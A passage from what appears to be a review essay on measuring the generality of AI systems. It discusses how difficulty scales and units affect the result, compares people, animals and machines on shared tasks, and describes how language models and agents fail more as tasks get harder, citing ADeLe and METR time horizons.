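On the first scale, more capable programs tend to be less general, while on the second they are very slightly more general. Both correlations are modest, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in generality on the first scale and 1% on the second. The change in the most general program is also tentative, because the support vector machine and the linear discriminant have similar spreads on the decision-tree scale (0.368 and 0.379), and a few different answers might have changed their order. The gap is much larger on the other scale, where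 the most general program has a spread of 0.113 and the most capable one has 0.194.

A flower surrounded by other species is hard for a program that judges by similarity, and a flower that takes many questions to identify is hard for a program that applies rules. The programs in the sample use both approaches and several others, so we have no strong reason to prefer either scale.

The second case used 23 AI systems and a human reference on 45 Atari games. The correlation between generality and capability was −0.01 with the human score as the reference and −0.17 with ranks. The two methods measure different things, because a system that barely beats the human score and one that doubles it both pass by the first method but may be far apart in rank. But the difference is weak evidence that the scale matters here, because with so few systems, chance alone would produce a correlation at least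 as far from zero as −0.17 about four times in ten.

### Minutes and doublings

Even when everyone agrees on which tasks are harder, the result depends on how far apart the scale places them. Suppose we measure a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it, a common choice in tests of AI agents. We can count that time in minutes or in doublings. In doublings, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from eight hours to sixteen. Three invented agents illustrate the difference between the two scales.

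| Agent | Always succeeds | Succeeds half the time | Spread in minutes | Spread in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 45 | 1 |
| B | Up to 8 hours | 8 to 32 hours | 720 | 1 |
| C | Up to 8 hours | 8 to 16 hours | 240 | 0.5 |

For agents like these, spread is half the width of the range where they succeed half the time. That range is 90 minutes wide for A and 1,440 minutes wide for B, so B's spread in minutes is sixteen times A's. Both ranges cover two doublings, so A and B are equally general when difficulty is measured in doublings. C is less general than A in minutes but more general in doublings.

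Now suppose that every system in a group is like A and B, and becomes fully unreliable at four times the task length where it first starts to fail. Generality would fall steadily as capability rose if length were measured in minutes, but would be the same for every system if it were measured in doublings. A claim that stronger systems are less general can therefore result from the choice of units.

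Normalising the figures solves only part of the problem. On a test with tasks from one minute to 64 hours long, the version of the formula without the square root gives A and B normalised generalities of 0.99 and 0.84 when difficulty is measured in minutes, and 0.97 and 0.95 when it is measured in doublings from one minute.

Hernández-Orallo notes that even a change to a logarithmic scale alters capability, and thinks scales make more sense if their units can be added. This seems to favour minutes, since two half-hour tasks take an hour, although Kt, the difficulty measure he recommends, is itself the logarithm of an amount of work. The better unit probably depends on the question. A manager who wants to know how many hours of work are at risk would use minutes, while someone comparing how sharply two systems fail, relative to the length of task they can handle, would use doublings. Only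 perfectly general agents are unaffected, because a perfect step remains one under any change of units that keeps the items in order.

### Whether people should set the scale

A scale based on human performance makes it easy to compare AI systems with people. It also works for almost any task that people can do, including tasks where nobody knows how to calculate Kt. Someone considering a system for a new task usually has some idea of how hard the task would be for a person, but no idea of how many bits it would take to describe the solution.

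The objection to a scale based on human difficulty is that it assumes that what is hard for people is hard in general. Suppose a machine solves every item that needs up to a certain amount of computing effort and none that needs more, and that this effort is unrelated to human difficulty. The machine is perfectly general on a scale of its own effort. On the human scale, it passes the same share of items at every level, so its normalised generality is zero. Likewise, a person who solves everything up to some level of human difficulty would have a flat curve on the machine's scale, so their normalised generality would be zero there.

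Burden makes a similar point about item response theory, which assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every subject. For example, people may find it easier to name the capitals of nearby countries, so the difficulty of "What is the capital of France?" depends on where they live. He also warns that an item may not test the same thing in a machine as it does in a person. Since the 1990s, purpose-built programs have outscored most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test that is a good indicator of fluid intelligence in people. Even a program that solves the hardest of these puzzles may be unable to do anything else.

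Defenders of the human scale can reply that users tend to expect a system to succeed at whatever they find easy themselves, so a low generality score on this scale is a fair warning to them. This is convincing if the aim is to measure how well people can predict the system's performance. But a low score then shows that the system differs from people, which is a weaker claim than that its abilities are narrow.

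Another reply is to use a scale based on resources, such as Kt. Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty calibrated on people or on current AI becomes circular or stops distinguishing between systems as AI improves. If no person can solve any of a hundred items, a human failure rate gives all of them the same difficulty. But his new scale is also influenced by people, because the small language model used to calculate difficulty learned from human text. He acknowledges that the test is biased towards English and Western culture. The original C-test avoided this by using a very simple computer with no prior knowledge. On such a machine, a list of English kings would be very hard to describe, although many people and language models could continue it immediately.

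Burden prefers to describe items by what they demand of an agent. For a maze, the demands might include its size and the number of obstacles, and evaluators would estimate how much of each a system can handle. One system might be good at large mazes but bad at obstacles, and another the reverse, and neither order of difficulty would be wrong. Researchers have since built scales of this kind for language models. These scales need experts to identify the right demands, and each demand requires its own capability estimate. Anyone who wants a single figure for generality still has to decide how to combine the capabilities, which for mazes means deciding how many obstacles are as hard as a doubling in size.

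### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Even on a good scale, a test that is too easy makes capable agents look general (a ceiling effect). Agent B from the earlier example would pass every task if the longest took eight hours. If the test includes only tasks that take 30 to 120 minutes, agent A passes half the items at every length and has a normalised generality of zero. This is a floor effect in the choice of items, because the test leaves out all the easier tasks that A never fails.

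Some methods remove the ends of the scale automatically. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to drop eight of the 49 Atari games, seven because no program reached the human score and one because every program did. Item response theory can't estimate a difficulty for such games, because the results don't show how much harder or easier they are than the rest. In his analysis of the C-test, Hernández-Orallo instead filled in the ends by assuming that people always succeed below a difficulty of 7 and never above 14. This assumption seems reasonable, but the resulting figures for people, a capability of 9.86 and a spread of 2.57, depend on it.

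An intrinsic scale can rank items that nobody has solved yet, which helps avoid a ceiling. In Hernández-Orallo's new test, the success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falls to one-third at a difficulty of about 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380 bits. Few items lie between those two levels, so the test leaves room for stronger models but may not measure them precisely.

### What an agreed scale would have to show

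The first requirement is that the scale predicts the results of agents that weren't used to set it. Results from people on letter series and from language models on the newer test give Kt some support here. But both tests involve only continuing a series, and an agreed scale would also have to work across subjects, so that an agent equally skilled at arithmetic and navigation fails at about the same difficulty in both. Otherwise, a system could look specialised only because the scale understates the difficulty of one subject's items. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but don't claim to have one.

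Arbitrary choices in building the scale should also have little effect on how systems rank. Switching between Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two reference models of similar size, changed which systems ranked as most general. If the ranking depends on whether difficulty is measured in minutes or doublings, supporters of the scale need to justify their unit without appealing to the result. Until a scale meets these conditions, researchers who report a system's generality should name the scale and its range, and repeat the calculation on at least one other plausible scale.

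## Humans, other animals and machines on the same kinds of task

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to people, other animals and programs, and concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and than the AI systems of 2021. But this conclusion depends on the few tests in which different kinds of agent attempted the same items. The rats, for example, took a test that no person or machine took, on a scale that counts odours, so their generality can't be compared with that of other agents.

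The table shows six of the tests. Each has its own difficulty scale and range, so a higher mean in one row doesn't show that its subjects are more general than those in another.

| Test | Subjects | What makes an item hard | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt, the effort of searching for a short program | 0.41 |
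| Object recognition | People, macaques, six neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Rank reached among the orangutans | 0.74 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | Percentile reached in a reference group | 0.91 |

### Mazes

In Elithorn's Perceptual Maze, a person traces a route through a lattice marked with yellow dots and succeeds by collecting the maximum possible number of dots. Scores correlate highly with scores on several intelligence tests. The 496 participants attempted 23 mazes with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41.

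About 13% of the people had a normalised generality below zero, which means they did better on harder mazes than on easier ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they may have used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

Luck could produce the same figure. If everyone's success rate fell evenly from 90% on the easiest maze to 50% on the hardest, about 9% of people would still do better on the harder mazes by chance, because there are only 23 mazes. If the rate fell only to 60%, about 15% would. With the square root dropped from the formula, a fall from 90% to 50% gives a normalised generality of 0.32, close to the published mean. So we might see these results even if all 496 people had the same curve.

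Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no dominant general factor in the maze results, since no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but they noted that some individuals were very general. However, in a group of people who all have the curve that falls from 90% to 50%, about a third would get a figure below 0.1 or above 0.6 by chance. Researchers would have to give the same people many more mazes to find out who is really more general.

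### Letter series

The letter test has 20 series to continue and 15 with a gap to fill. The 48 people who took it had a mean normalised generality of 0.45.

Most of the 12 programs were very simple. Six of them each gave one fixed letter as the answer to every question. Such a program is right only when its letter is the answer, which usually has little to do with how hard the series is, so its capability is very low and its curve is nearly flat. The program that always answered *a* looked more general than the rest only because *a* was the answer to a few easy questions.

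Two other programs looked for arithmetic progressions, as in *a, c, e, g*, where each letter is two places after the one before. They had capabilities between 11 and 12, among the best results on the test, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series based on progressions but failed simple ones based on other patterns.

This is weak evidence about machines as a class, because these programs were written for one kind of pattern. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs to fit examples, was not designed for letter series, and its capability and generality were both near the middle of the human range. The difference between special-purpose and general-purpose designs seems to have mattered more here than the difference between machines and people.

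### Recognising distorted images

The object recognition data come from Rajalingham and colleagues (2018), who collected millions of trials. In each trial, a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, appeared for a tenth of a second. The subject then saw two clear pictures, such as a zebra and a dromedary, and chose the one that matched. The subjects were 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated the difficulty of each image from four features of its distortion.

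People had both the highest capability and the highest generality. The network GoogLeNet v3 came second on both. People and macaques always had success rates above 0.6 on the easiest images (difficulty 2 or less), but none of the networks did. If these rates are plain proportions of correct answers, 0.6 is a low standard, because guessing between two pictures gives 0.5. The networks' failures still matter because failures on easy items add the most to the spread.

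The results for people and for macaques are each averaged over the whole group, so the comparison has only eight data points. If all members of a group attempt the same items, the squared spread of their average curve equals the mean of their individual squared spreads plus the variance of their capabilities. For example, two perfectly general agents with capabilities of 3 and 7 each have a spread of zero, but their average curve has a spread of 2.

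Averaging over a group can therefore make its members look less general than they are, but not more. People ranked first for generality despite this disadvantage, which makes the result more convincing. But the range of difficulty was narrow, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge, and the networks are now at least eight years old.

### A test where simple machines were more general

People don't always do better than machines. Hernández-Orallo's collection of code and data includes results from Lambda-One, a benchmark that researchers used to compare people with Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a simple method of learning from rewards that keeps updating an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Over 140 experiments, people and programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general.

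Both curves are group averages, and the averaging may have made the programs look more general than people only because the programs differ less from one another. Suppose every person were perfectly general, but capability varied between people with a standard deviation of 2. Their average curve would have a spread of 2. Copies of one perfectly general algorithm would have nearly the same capability, so their average curve would have a spread close to zero. We would need each person's own curve to find out whether this explains the difference.

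Even so, the result counts against any claim that people are more general on every test, though it doesn't show that Q-learning is general more broadly. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested a program based on Q-learning on nine tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents. The program succeeded 98% of the time at learning to press the correct lever for a reward and 100% of the time at moving to another compartment to avoid something unpleasant. It scored zero on the mazes, so a benchmark with only the first two tasks would make it look much more capable than it is.

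### Rats and odours

The rat data come from April and colleagues (2013). On each trial, a rat had to tell a new odour from one it had already smelled in that session. The number of odours to remember rose during the session, up to 72. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues averaged the results of ten rats over sessions of different lengths and grouped the number of odours in tens.

Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, so the number of odours predicted poorly whether a rat would succeed. A rat with a completely flat curve has a normalised generality of zero whether it is right 90% or 60% of the time, so low generality doesn't mean that a rat has a bad memory.

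The mean of 0.28 is also hard to translate into a curve because the printed formula needs correcting. For a rat that is right 85% of the time overall, 0.28 means a steady fall from about 96% to 74% if we drop the square root. If we keep the root and restore the sign afterwards, the fall is only from about 88% to 82%, which is close to flat.

The flat curves cast doubt on a common way of scoring the task, which is to count a rat's correct choices before its first mistake and subtract one. This "span" makes sense if the rat's memory has a fixed capacity. But a rat that is right 90% of the time at every stage makes nine correct choices, on average, before its first mistake. Its average span would be eight, even though it does just as well with seventy odours as with eight.

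### Orangutans and the primate battery

The 53 orangutans took five tests of physical cognition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no difficulty scale for these tests, so they used ranks and created a pass-or-fail item for each rank an animal might reach on a task. An orangutan that passes one item automatically passes all the easier items in the same task, so only differences between tasks can add to its spread.

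The mean of 0.74 is therefore no evidence that orangutans who are good at one physical task are good at the others. If an orangutan's rank on each task were random, its squared spread would be the variance of its five ranks, which averages about 0.067 when ranks run from 0 to 1. The squared spread of a flat curve with the same capability would average about 0.233. The orangutan's normalised generality would then be about 1 − 0.067/0.233 = 0.71 without the root, or 0.84 with it, although ties between animals could change these values somewhat.

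The Primate Cognition Test Battery, which covers physical and social tasks, gives a stronger result. The data come from Herrmann and colleagues (2007), whose human subjects were two-year-old children. Here an item's difficulty is a percentile in a reference group. If an agent's percentiles on different tasks were random and unrelated, its normalised generality without the root would average between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the number of tasks. The reported mean of 0.91 is higher, which suggests some consistency across tasks, though that mean also depends on the reference group.

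The 0.91 figure covers humans, chimpanzees and orangutans together, so it doesn't show whether the children were more general than the apes. Herrmann and colleagues used the data to argue that humans have evolved specialised skills of social cognition. Their argument is compatible with the 0.91 figure, because an agent can perform fairly evenly across tasks and still be better at one group of them.

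Larger collections of ape results could show how evenly each animal performs across tasks, as long as they follow the same animals through many tasks and researchers can find a difficulty scale that doesn't come from the same results. The *EVApeCognition* database (2026) combines 262 data sets from 150 publications on great apes.

### Animal experiments rebuilt for machines

Comparing machines with animals is difficult because most animal experiments involve physical objects. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) recreates such experiments in a 3D computer simulation. The agent moves around a square arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. It gains points by touching green or yellow spheres, which represent food, and loses points when it touches red spheres and as time passes.

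The Animal-AI Testbed has 300 tasks arranged in ten levels, with three versions of each task. The lowest level only requires the agent to find food in the open. Higher levels include detours around obstacles, food that rolls out of sight, choices between different amounts of food, and the use of objects as tools. In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, developers knew which objects might appear but not what the tasks were, so they couldn't train their agents on the test.

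*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 tasks, four from each level. The scores are shares of the maximum points.

| | Children | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rank correlation between level and average score | −0.82 | −0.38 |

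The children and the agents did about equally well on the first two levels, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children solved each task.

Voudouris and colleagues reason that an agent with general abilities should do worse as the levels get harder, while an agent with narrow abilities might do well or badly at any level. The children's scores fell steadily with level, but the AI agents' scores had no statistically significant correlation with it.

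This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a correlation of −0.38 across only ten levels could easily arise by chance or hide a real trend. Across the 40 separate tasks, the agents' scores did fall with level, with a correlation of −0.27, compared with −0.42 for the children. The scores of the two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, each had a significant correlation of −0.51 with level. Voudouris and colleagues also call their levels somewhat arbitrary and centred on humans, so a smooth decline in the children's scores may partly reflect how people chose the levels.

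The sample also leaves out many of the agents that failed easy tasks. Voudouris and colleagues excluded any child or agent that passed fewer than two of the four first-level tasks, to remove agents that couldn't navigate and children whose game might have crashed. This removed 7 of 59 children and 24 of 54 agents. The rule is reasonable for comparing how well agents reason about objects, but it makes the AI group look more reliable on easy tasks than it was.

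### Two agents with the same score

Uneven performance is clearest in individual agents. Ironbar and Trrrrr had almost identical mean scores (0.490 and 0.488), both at the 22nd percentile of the children, but their results on particular levels were very different.

| Level | Ironbar's percentile among children | Trrrrr's percentile among children |
|---|---|---|
| 1: finding food | 97 | 46 |
| 2: choosing between foods | 38 | 72 |
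| 3: obstacles | 12 | 4 |
| 6: earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 1 | 18 |
| 7: earlier tasks with the lights going out | 62 | 74 |
| 8: hidden objects | 25 | 0 |

Small changes to a task sometimes had a large effect on an agent's performance. Trrrrr did well on a task with a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y and the agent was outside it, but very poorly when their positions were swapped. In another task, an agent had to wait for two yellow spheres before taking a green one, because touching the green one ended the task. Ironbar managed this with the lights on but not when they went out from time to time, while Trrrrr managed it only when the lights went out. These results make it hard to credit either agent with a general ability to wait for a better reward.

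Each level had only four tasks, so a percentile for one level is imprecise, and some children may have been just as uneven as the agents. The agents' reaction speed also affected the comparison. The agents received their own movement speed as data, while the children had to read theirs from a display, which may explain why both agents did well in the dark. But it is hard to attribute failures such as repeatedly driving into a transparent wall with food behind it to the controls.

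These agents came from a competition in 2019, and most had learned by trial and error in the simulation. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new version of the simulation and tested newer learning systems, including Dreamer-v3. It also lists a much larger stock of experiments, with over 12,000 tasks just on keeping track of hidden objects. With so many tasks, researchers could measure one agent's success at each level of difficulty far more precisely than with four. The simulation is meant to be simple enough for animals such as primates to play, which would allow direct comparisons between animals and machines.

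### Language models on the same tests

Unlike the competition agents, language models were not trained in the simulation. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tasks. The models received pictures of the arena and replied with commands such as "go" and "turn". They completed some tasks on the first two levels, but their success dropped quickly after that. They never did better than the ten best competition agents, and they did worse than the children at every level. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference.

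The models scored close to zero on the later levels, so the test shows little about how their abilities are distributed there. The scores are also two years old, and *CogGym* (2026) warns that conclusions from a few models at one date quickly lose relevance.

In CheeseBench, Bugaud tested more recent models on tasks presented as maps made of text characters. The models weren't told the goal and had to discover it from the rewards. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, had an average success rate of 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38% for an agent acting at random.

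In one task, the agent had to collect the food in four arms of an eight-arm maze without entering any arm twice. Rodents succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the best of the smaller, openly available models. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time and GPT-4.1 never did. Conclusions about "language models" therefore depend heavily on which models were tested, and can quickly go out of date.

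These results don't show that the best model is better than a rat at what the original experiments measure. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, and no rodent did these versions of the tasks. In the laboratory version of the Morris water maze, a rodent has to find a platform hidden under the water and remember where it is. The text version shows the platform on the map, so a simple search program that reads the map can go straight to it.

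The scoring also favours the models. Each model attempted every task with three views of the map, and only the result from its best view counted. The leading models had ten attempts per view. A model with a true success rate of 70% in all three views would score about 82% on average this way, because the best of three small samples usually overstates the true rate. That gain of about 12 points is larger than the gap of about 8 points between the rodents and the best model.

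*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) reports how models that can read images performed on 12 tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. GPT-5's average success rate was 81% at the easiest level, 62% at the next and 51% at the hardest. Its scores varied more between tasks than between levels. At the easiest level it scored 100% on five tasks but 30% on one and 36% on another, and at the hardest level it still scored 100% on one task.

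An average curve for GPT-5 would show a moderate decline and hide most of this pattern. The model may not be failing easy items, though, because "easiest" means only easier than the other items in the same task. The easiest level of one task might be harder for everyone than the hardest level of another. Children's scores on all 12 tasks would put the levels on one scale and help settle the question.

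### Failing for reasons unrelated to the task

A subject can have an ability and still fail a test of it because of how the test requires it to see, move or answer. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of dogs and object permanence, the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The design of some earlier experiments obscured what dogs could do, but later studies with several independent measures suggest that they have object permanence.

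In the Animal-AI tasks, most children did badly at freeing food by moving a hook-shaped block, although babies can pull in an object with a string before they are a year old. In the simulation, the hook was so large that players couldn't see the whole scene at once, and they had no way to pull. When the children were grouped by their results, those who often played games with a joystick tended to fall into a different group from those who didn't, while age made little difference.

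Mecattaf and colleagues describe similar problems for language models. A model received one picture after each set of commands, so if it turned all the way round, it could miss food it had passed halfway through the turn. It had at most 30 sets of commands per task, while the children were limited only by time. The children could also learn from one task to the next, but the models started each task afresh.

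Such problems can affect measured generality more than capability, because they cause failures even on very easy items. Suppose an agent can solve everything up to difficulty 5, but clumsy controls make it fail a fifth of the items it could otherwise solve. Its measured capability falls from 5 to 4, while its spread rises from 0 to 2. Anyone looking only at the results would conclude that the agent lacked generality.

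We can sometimes detect this by changing the controls but not the task. In CheeseBench, one small model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it had to choose at once and how much of its history it could see. Bugaud therefore treats the scores as describing a model together with its interface. To compare the generality of a person, a rat and a machine, researchers would need to show that each can handle the equipment, for example by checking that it almost never fails tasks that only require using the equipment.

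## How current language models and agents fail as tasks get harder

Tests published since 2024 show that language models fail more often as tasks get harder. The decline is usually gradual, and it can begin with tasks that most people would call easy. People therefore often can't rely on a model for every task below some difficulty and keep only the harder ones for themselves.

### Better at hard questions, still wrong on easy ones

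In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. The researchers asked the models five kinds of question, each with its own measure of difficulty.

| Task | What makes an item hard |
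|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within some distance of a given city | How little known the given city is |
| Answering science questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
| Reformatting or editing information | Length of the text and amount of change |

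To put the five tasks on one scale, the researchers asked people to estimate how likely a person was to fail, and used their estimates to convert each task's difficulty measure into a score from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, for example, and unscrambling "efe" scores about 18.

For almost every model and task, success fell as this figure rose, so people's expectations helped predict which questions a model would get wrong. But models still made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty, including the easiest. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level of any task. Getting more hard questions right raises a model's capability, but its generality stays low if it still fails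 easy ones.

The easiest level of a task wasn't always easy for people. Naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty rating of about 92, so the geography task may have had few easy questions. The GPT models' failures on short anagrams are better evidence that they fail on questions people find easy.

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, where the model declined to answer or wrote something that wasn't an answer. Early models often avoided questions. Later models, trained to follow instructions, gave plausible wrong answers instead, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Both count as failures on a success curve, although a model that declined every question above its limit would be much safer to use than one that answered wrongly. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, so human checking didn't make up for the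 loss of avoidance.

### Tests on newer models

The newest of those models are three years old, and some later results look more like those of a general agent. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), five models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. Most of their errors were on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge.

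Other failures have little to do with difficulty. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each model three times. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed at least one run entirely. If a model completes two runs perfectly and fails the third, either good run alone suggests that it can do everything, while averaging all three gives a success rate of 67% at every level of difficulty.

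Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro ten times each to build a web page for practising three chess puzzles, each solvable by checkmate in one move. No model could do it reliably, usually because the chess positions were invalid. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, which many novice programmers would find harder than checking that the puzzles worked. This is one task, chosen because models fail it, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

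### Scoring each item for what it demands

A single difficulty scale doesn't show why a model fails an item. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each item by what it demands, as Burden recommends, using 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above".

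Written rubrics describe each level and give examples. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to the 16,108 items in ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which come from 20 existing benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the items. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability to meet one kind of demand, Zhou and colleagues plot its success rate at each level of that demand. Because most items make several demands, they keep only the items at each level on which no other demand is higher. They then fit an S-shaped curve and take the area under it as the model's ability. This is Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' definition of capability, applied separately to each demand. For most such curves, the area is about equal to the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

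*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences, and its average score on the roughly 3,800 items used to measure that ability is 62%. Repeating each of the 699 hardest items 500 times would lower the average to about 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

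These figures also give a rough estimate of the curve's steepness. An S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at level 4.3 and 40% at level 5 is at about 68% at level 3 and 79% at level 2. Its spread is nearly three levels, on a scale of only about five. If this is close to the real curve, the model fails about one item in five at level 2, which is far below its ability.

The curves are steeper on the scales for attention and for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, where models mostly succeed at levels 1 and 2 and mostly fail at level 5. Knowledge of the social sciences has the flattest curves, so the level of that demand is the weakest predictor of whether a model will succeed.

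Part of the decline in each curve comes from other demands rising as well, because items at level 4 of one demand may have other demands up to level 4, while items at level 2 can't have any above 2. The curves are also fitted to an artificial point of zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. The battery has few good items at level 5 or above, so the curves beyond that level are largely an assumption.

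### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues tested the scales by training a simple program to predict, from an item's ratings, whether a given model would solve it. Given a random item that the model solved and a random item that it failed, the program assigned the solved item a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% for items from tasks the program hadn't seen in training, and 75% for items from unseen benchmarks.

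A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks, but dropped to 79% on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model whose success it predicted. The program that used the ratings took four seconds on a laptop.

Even on familiar tasks, the ratings do not predict performance perfectly, so some failures either depend on something the 18 scales leave out or vary by chance. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 84%, because grading mistakes and flawed questions make any predictor look worse.

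The ratings can also explain why people disagree about whether language models reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on a larger model's output, has ability ratings between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning, but its scores vary widely across four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Score | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 |
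| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Lower reasoning demands than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning around level 4, sometimes 5 |

The model could seem to reason well or hardly at all, depending on whether one looks only at the first row or only at the last. Even the first row is some way from a perfect step, since the model fails almost one in ten problems whose reasoning demands are at least two levels below its ability.

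### How profiles differ between models

Of the 15 models tested on ADeLe, OpenAI's o1 was the strongest, answering 84% of items correctly. Larger models had more knowledge in every field. Models trained to work through a problem before answering were better at logic, handling quantities and picking out relevant information, even when they were small. They also did better on questions about people's beliefs and intentions, although only about 300 items tested this. Making models larger brought diminishing returns, and the two largest models in the LLaMA and DeepSeek families differed little in ability.

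*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to six AI systems, with 18 capabilities chosen for their relevance to work. These cover memory, control of attention and action, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5.

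The systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families. This suggests that different model families tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a company choosing tasks for AI may learn more from considering which capabilities a task needs than from comparing vendors. Prunty and colleagues note that language models hold far more factual knowledge than any person, but that perception and action in visually complex surroundings remain fragile in systems that otherwise look highly capable.

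They compare a capability to the greatest height an athlete can clear in the high jump, though they call the analogy simplistic. It describes an agent with zero spread, which succeeds at every task up to a certain difficulty and fails at every harder one. In ADeLe's curves, success declines gradually as difficulty rises.

The researchers also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work, and combined their answers with the profiles to score how suitable each system was. The employees rated relative importance, not the minimum level a task requires. Suppose a capability where a system is at level 5 has 90% of the weight for a task, and one where it is at level 0 has 10%. The weighted average would be 4.5 out of 5, but if the task can't be done without the second capability, the system will fail every time. The researchers therefore recommend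 using the scores to choose what to pilot, not to replace a pilot.

### Working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Most of its tasks are in software. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating success rate to task length, on a scale where each step doubles the length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve falls to 80%.

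If an agent completed every task up to some level of difficulty and failed every harder one, the two horizons would be the same. The gap between them therefore measures how gradually the agent's success rate falls as tasks get harder. For a curve of this shape, the spread is about 1.3 times the gap.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Gap in doublings | Spread in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
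| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | At least 16 h | At least 2.4 | At least 3.1 |

A gap of 3.4 doublings is wide. The curve for Opus 4.5 implies that the model fails about 9% of tasks that take a person five minutes, even though it completes half of those that take nearly five hours.

The two rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, so Mythos Preview may only appear more general than Opus 4.5. METR used different versions of its task suite for the two models, and its 50% figure for Mythos is only a lower bound with a wide margin of error, because the suite has too few very long tasks. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours, the gap would be 3.4 doublings, the same as for Opus 4.5. In minutes, the gap grew from 262 for Opus 4.5 to at least 774 for Mythos.

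ADeLe's scale for how long an item takes is also logarithmic, but Zhou and colleagues don't think it measures a cognitive ability. Ten simple sums take longer than one without requiring any better arithmetic. An agent that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A long task can be hard only because it offers more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that this explains much of AI agents' performance.

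### A constant risk of failure

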